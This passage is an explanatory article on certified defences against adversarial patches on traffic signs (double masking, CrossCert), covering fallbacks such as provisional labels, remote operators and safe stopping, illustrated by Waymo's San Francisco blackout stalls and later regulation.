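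Adding evidence to the scene can also help. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving each digit its own colour in pictures of handwritten digits. The share of pictures that a voting defence could certify for recovery rose from 52.8% to 86.0%. They call this a toy example, but suggest that more varied textures on traffic signs might help in the same way. An attacker who covers part of a coloured sign leaves the colour of the rest visible.

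### Acting safely under every plausible label

The system often does not need to know which label is right. If the masked copies of a sign receive the labels "50" and "100", a car can drive at 50 and stay within the limit either way.

An action that is safe under the labels of all the masked copies is guaranteed to be safe under the true label if the clean image had the plain detector's certificate, because the copy that hides the patch then still has the true label. The detector has already computed these labels, so the method adds no delay and needs no second round of masking. HiCert's extra certificates do not give this guarantee, because they allow the copy that hides the patch to have a wrong label.

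The attacker cannot remove the true label from the list but can add others. Adding "20" would make every passing car slow to 20, and adding "stop" could cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes sharply. For some lists, no single action is safe for long. A car choosing between "no entry" and "50" can slow down, but must soon get help or stop.

Sometimes the plausible labels share a broader category that is good enough. Huang and colleagues show an ImageNet picture of a mud turtle that triggers an alert even without a patch, because 69 masked copies receive the label "mud turtle" and 53 receive "terrapin". A photo service could file it under "turtles". However, the detector can miss an attack on an uncertified image like this one. With a patch added, all 122 copies received "terrapin", and the detector raised no alert.

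### Running double masking after the alert

A developer can also compute a recovered label once the detector has alerted. One-mask detection and double masking share their first round, so a combined system is simple:

1. Run the base classifier on the whole picture and on all 36 one-mask copies.
2. If all 37 labels are the same, return that label without an alert.
3. Otherwise, raise an alert and run the second round of double masking, reusing the labels from the first.

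PatchCleanser skips its second round when the classifier gives every masked copy the same label, so the combined system needs only one extra classifier run on most pictures. The combined system returns the same label as double masking, so every recovery certificate stays valid. The plain detector's certificates also stay valid, because the combined system alerts on the same pictures as the detector and returns the same label when it does not alert.

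CrossCert (Zhou et al.) notes that correct recovered labels also come with an alert. The alert therefore doesn't indicate whether the recovered label is trustworthy.

For example, suppose the classifier labels 35 masked copies of a speed sign "100" and one "50". The sign may be a 50 km/h sign with a patch that this one mask covers, or a clean 100 km/h sign on which the mask hides the part of the number the classifier relies on. If the label stays "50" whichever second mask is added to that copy, double masking returns "50" in both cases, which is correct for the patched sign but wrong for the clean one.

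When attacks are rare, most alerts come from clean pictures. The recovered labels for these pictures are unproven, because a clean picture whose masked copies disagree cannot have a recovery certificate. Recovery may also make the labels slightly less accurate. PatchCleanser's vision transformer was 0.9 percentage points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than the undefended network, and nearly all of that loss must come from pictures that reached the second round of masking. If these were about a quarter of the total, accuracy among them fell by 3 or 4 points.

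The system should therefore mark a recovered label as provisional and keep the alert. It can use a provisional label for reversible actions, such as choosing which lane to slow down in or suggesting an answer to a member of staff, but not to cancel an inspection. The same attacker can make the label wrong on an image without a recovery certificate, or delay it by forcing extra rounds of masking.

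### What the revised majority exit can signal

CrossCert's version of double masking tests every mask in the second round, so no allowed patch can make an image with a recovery certificate reach the majority exit. If an image reaches that exit and the attacker stayed within the threat model, the clean image had no recovery certificate.

The revision never changes the label that the algorithm returns. If two masks pass, the copy with both masks applied belongs to both of their second rounds, so the masks must have the same label, and only one label can pass. If that label belongs to a dissenter, the original algorithm returns it too. Otherwise, both versions return the majority label.

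A label that passes the second round may still be wrong. In the earlier stop-sign example with three masks, the classifier labelled the clean sign "stop" under each single mask but "yield" under A and B together. Only mask A hides the patch. The table compares two patches the attacker might use:

| Masks applied | Patch designed to give "yield" | Patch designed to give "80" |
|---|---|---|
| A | stop | stop |
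| B | yield | 80 |
| C | yield | 80 |
| A and B | yield | yield |
| A and C | stop | stop |
| B and C | yield | 80 |
| Masks that pass the second round | B | None |
| Result | "yield", no signal | "80", with a signal |

The signal detects the second attack but misses the first, where mask B passes with the wrong label. The plain detector alerts on both. Cancelling alerts whenever some mask passes would reduce their number, but it would also let the "yield" attack through on an image that the detector had certified. Zhou and colleagues warn that adding a condition only to the alert rule invalidates the detection guarantee in this way.

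The exit is more useful for sorting alerts. If no mask passes, the system can ignore the recovered label and immediately hand over to a person or stop safely. If a mask passes, the system can use the recovered label provisionally while it waits.

### Handing over to a person

People can usually read a sign with a sticker on it, even when the sticker causes the classifier to fail. People reviewing alerts would mostly correct ordinary mistakes, because real attacks make up a tiny share of alerts.

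Handing over to the driver takes time, though. At 50 km/h, a car travels 69 metres if the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control, and 139 metres if the driver needs ten. A car that first alerts 60 metres from a sign therefore has to slow down by itself in either case. An attacker who cannot fool the driver can still trigger a handover at a bad moment, such as just before a junction.

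A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so it may ask a remote operator. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and tested this arrangement on a large scale. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

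SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives a more serious account. It reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo's representative told the state regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders.

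The support lines failed along with the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also affected the mobile phone networks that remote help depends on.

Remote operators cannot be the first response to alerts from a detector like the plain one, which alerts on at least 23% of clean signs in GTSRB. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. If all 70 were on duty and each request took one minute, answering one request from each of 1,500 cars would take 21 minutes. Even on an ordinary day, each car could ask for help only once every 43 minutes. If a car read one sign a minute and asked about every alert, its detector could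 alert on no more than about 2.3% of signs.

The requests in the San Francisco backlog had a common cause, though it was not an attacker, and they did not come from a patch detector. A patch on a sign at a busy junction could create a similar backlog, because every passing car would send a request about the same sign. Software that groups requests by location could let one operator answer them all, but a wrong answer would then affect every car.

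Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo did eventually pause service and tell its cars to pull over. It can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional power cut, so cars don't need to send queries about unlit traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

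That works for a power cut because the company can confirm the outage independently. Telling cars to trust their labels after a surge of patch alerts would be a mistake, since an attacker may have caused the surge to get that response. The company would first need a reliable source for the correct sign, such as a recent inspection.

### Stopping safely

If nobody can respond in time, the remaining option is to stop the car. Stopping requires no label, but its consequences depend heavily on where the car stops. Pulling into a parking bay may delay the trip by a few minutes, while stopping in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. An attacker can exploit this by placing a patch where cars have nowhere to pull over.

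One stopped car also makes it harder for others to stop well. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. Clearing them could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

US states have started to regulate the consequences of driverless cars stopping. A California law required operators to have a phone line by July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state will also penalise companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes, Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. New Texas regulations will require licences and emergency response plans for driverless fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response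 incidents* (2026). A company that uses stopping as its fallback therefore needs staff who can move the car quickly.

Regulators have also acted against cars that kept going when they should have stopped. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that later that month Waymo recalled its fleet to update its software for closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. Neither stopping nor driving on is a safe default everywhere, so the developer has to set the penalties in the decision rule for each type of road.

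### What to log and when to look for a patch

For each alert, the system should save the original picture, the time, the camera's position, and the label and confidence for every masked copy. It should also record which exit double masking took, which fallback the system used, and what the person or other sensor found. Those findings give the developer true labels for at least some alerts, which can be used to measure p for the decision rule. The developer also needs a random sample of pictures that raised no alert, because errors in those pictures would otherwise never appear in the log.

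The masks that produced dissenting labels show an inspector where to look. If a patch fools the classifier whenever it is visible, the dissenting labels come from the masked copies that hide it. On a clean picture, a mask may produce a dissenting label by covering an important part of the object. The detector cannot distinguish these cases, but a person who looks at the region under the mask often can. An attacker may add decoys, so the inspector should check the region under every mask that produced a dissenting label.

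Comparing alerts over time helps locate the cause. If the dissenting masks stay at the same place in the image while the scene changes, the cause is probably on the camera. Huang and colleagues mention a blurred part of the lens as a natural example, and a sticker on the lens would behave similarly. If the masks follow one sign in images from different passing cars, the cause is on or near the sign.

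An operator can calculate how many alerts justify a visit to a sign. Suppose one sign in 10,000 has a patch that always triggers an alert, and a clean sign triggers one on 24% of passes. If passes were independent, the chance of a patch would be 11% after five alerts in a row, 34% after six and 90% after eight. If a visit costs 20 and leaving a patch in place costs 100, the operator should send someone once the chance exceeds 20%, which happens at the sixth alert.

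Real passes are not independent, because a clean sign that confuses the classifier once will probably confuse it again. Eight alerts in a row are therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. A change in a sign's record is stronger evidence. If cars have read a sign for months without an alert and now every car alerts on it, someone should inspect it, even after only two or three passes. The inspector should photograph anything stuck to the sign before removing it, so that the developer can measure its size in the image and check whether the masks were large enough to cover it.
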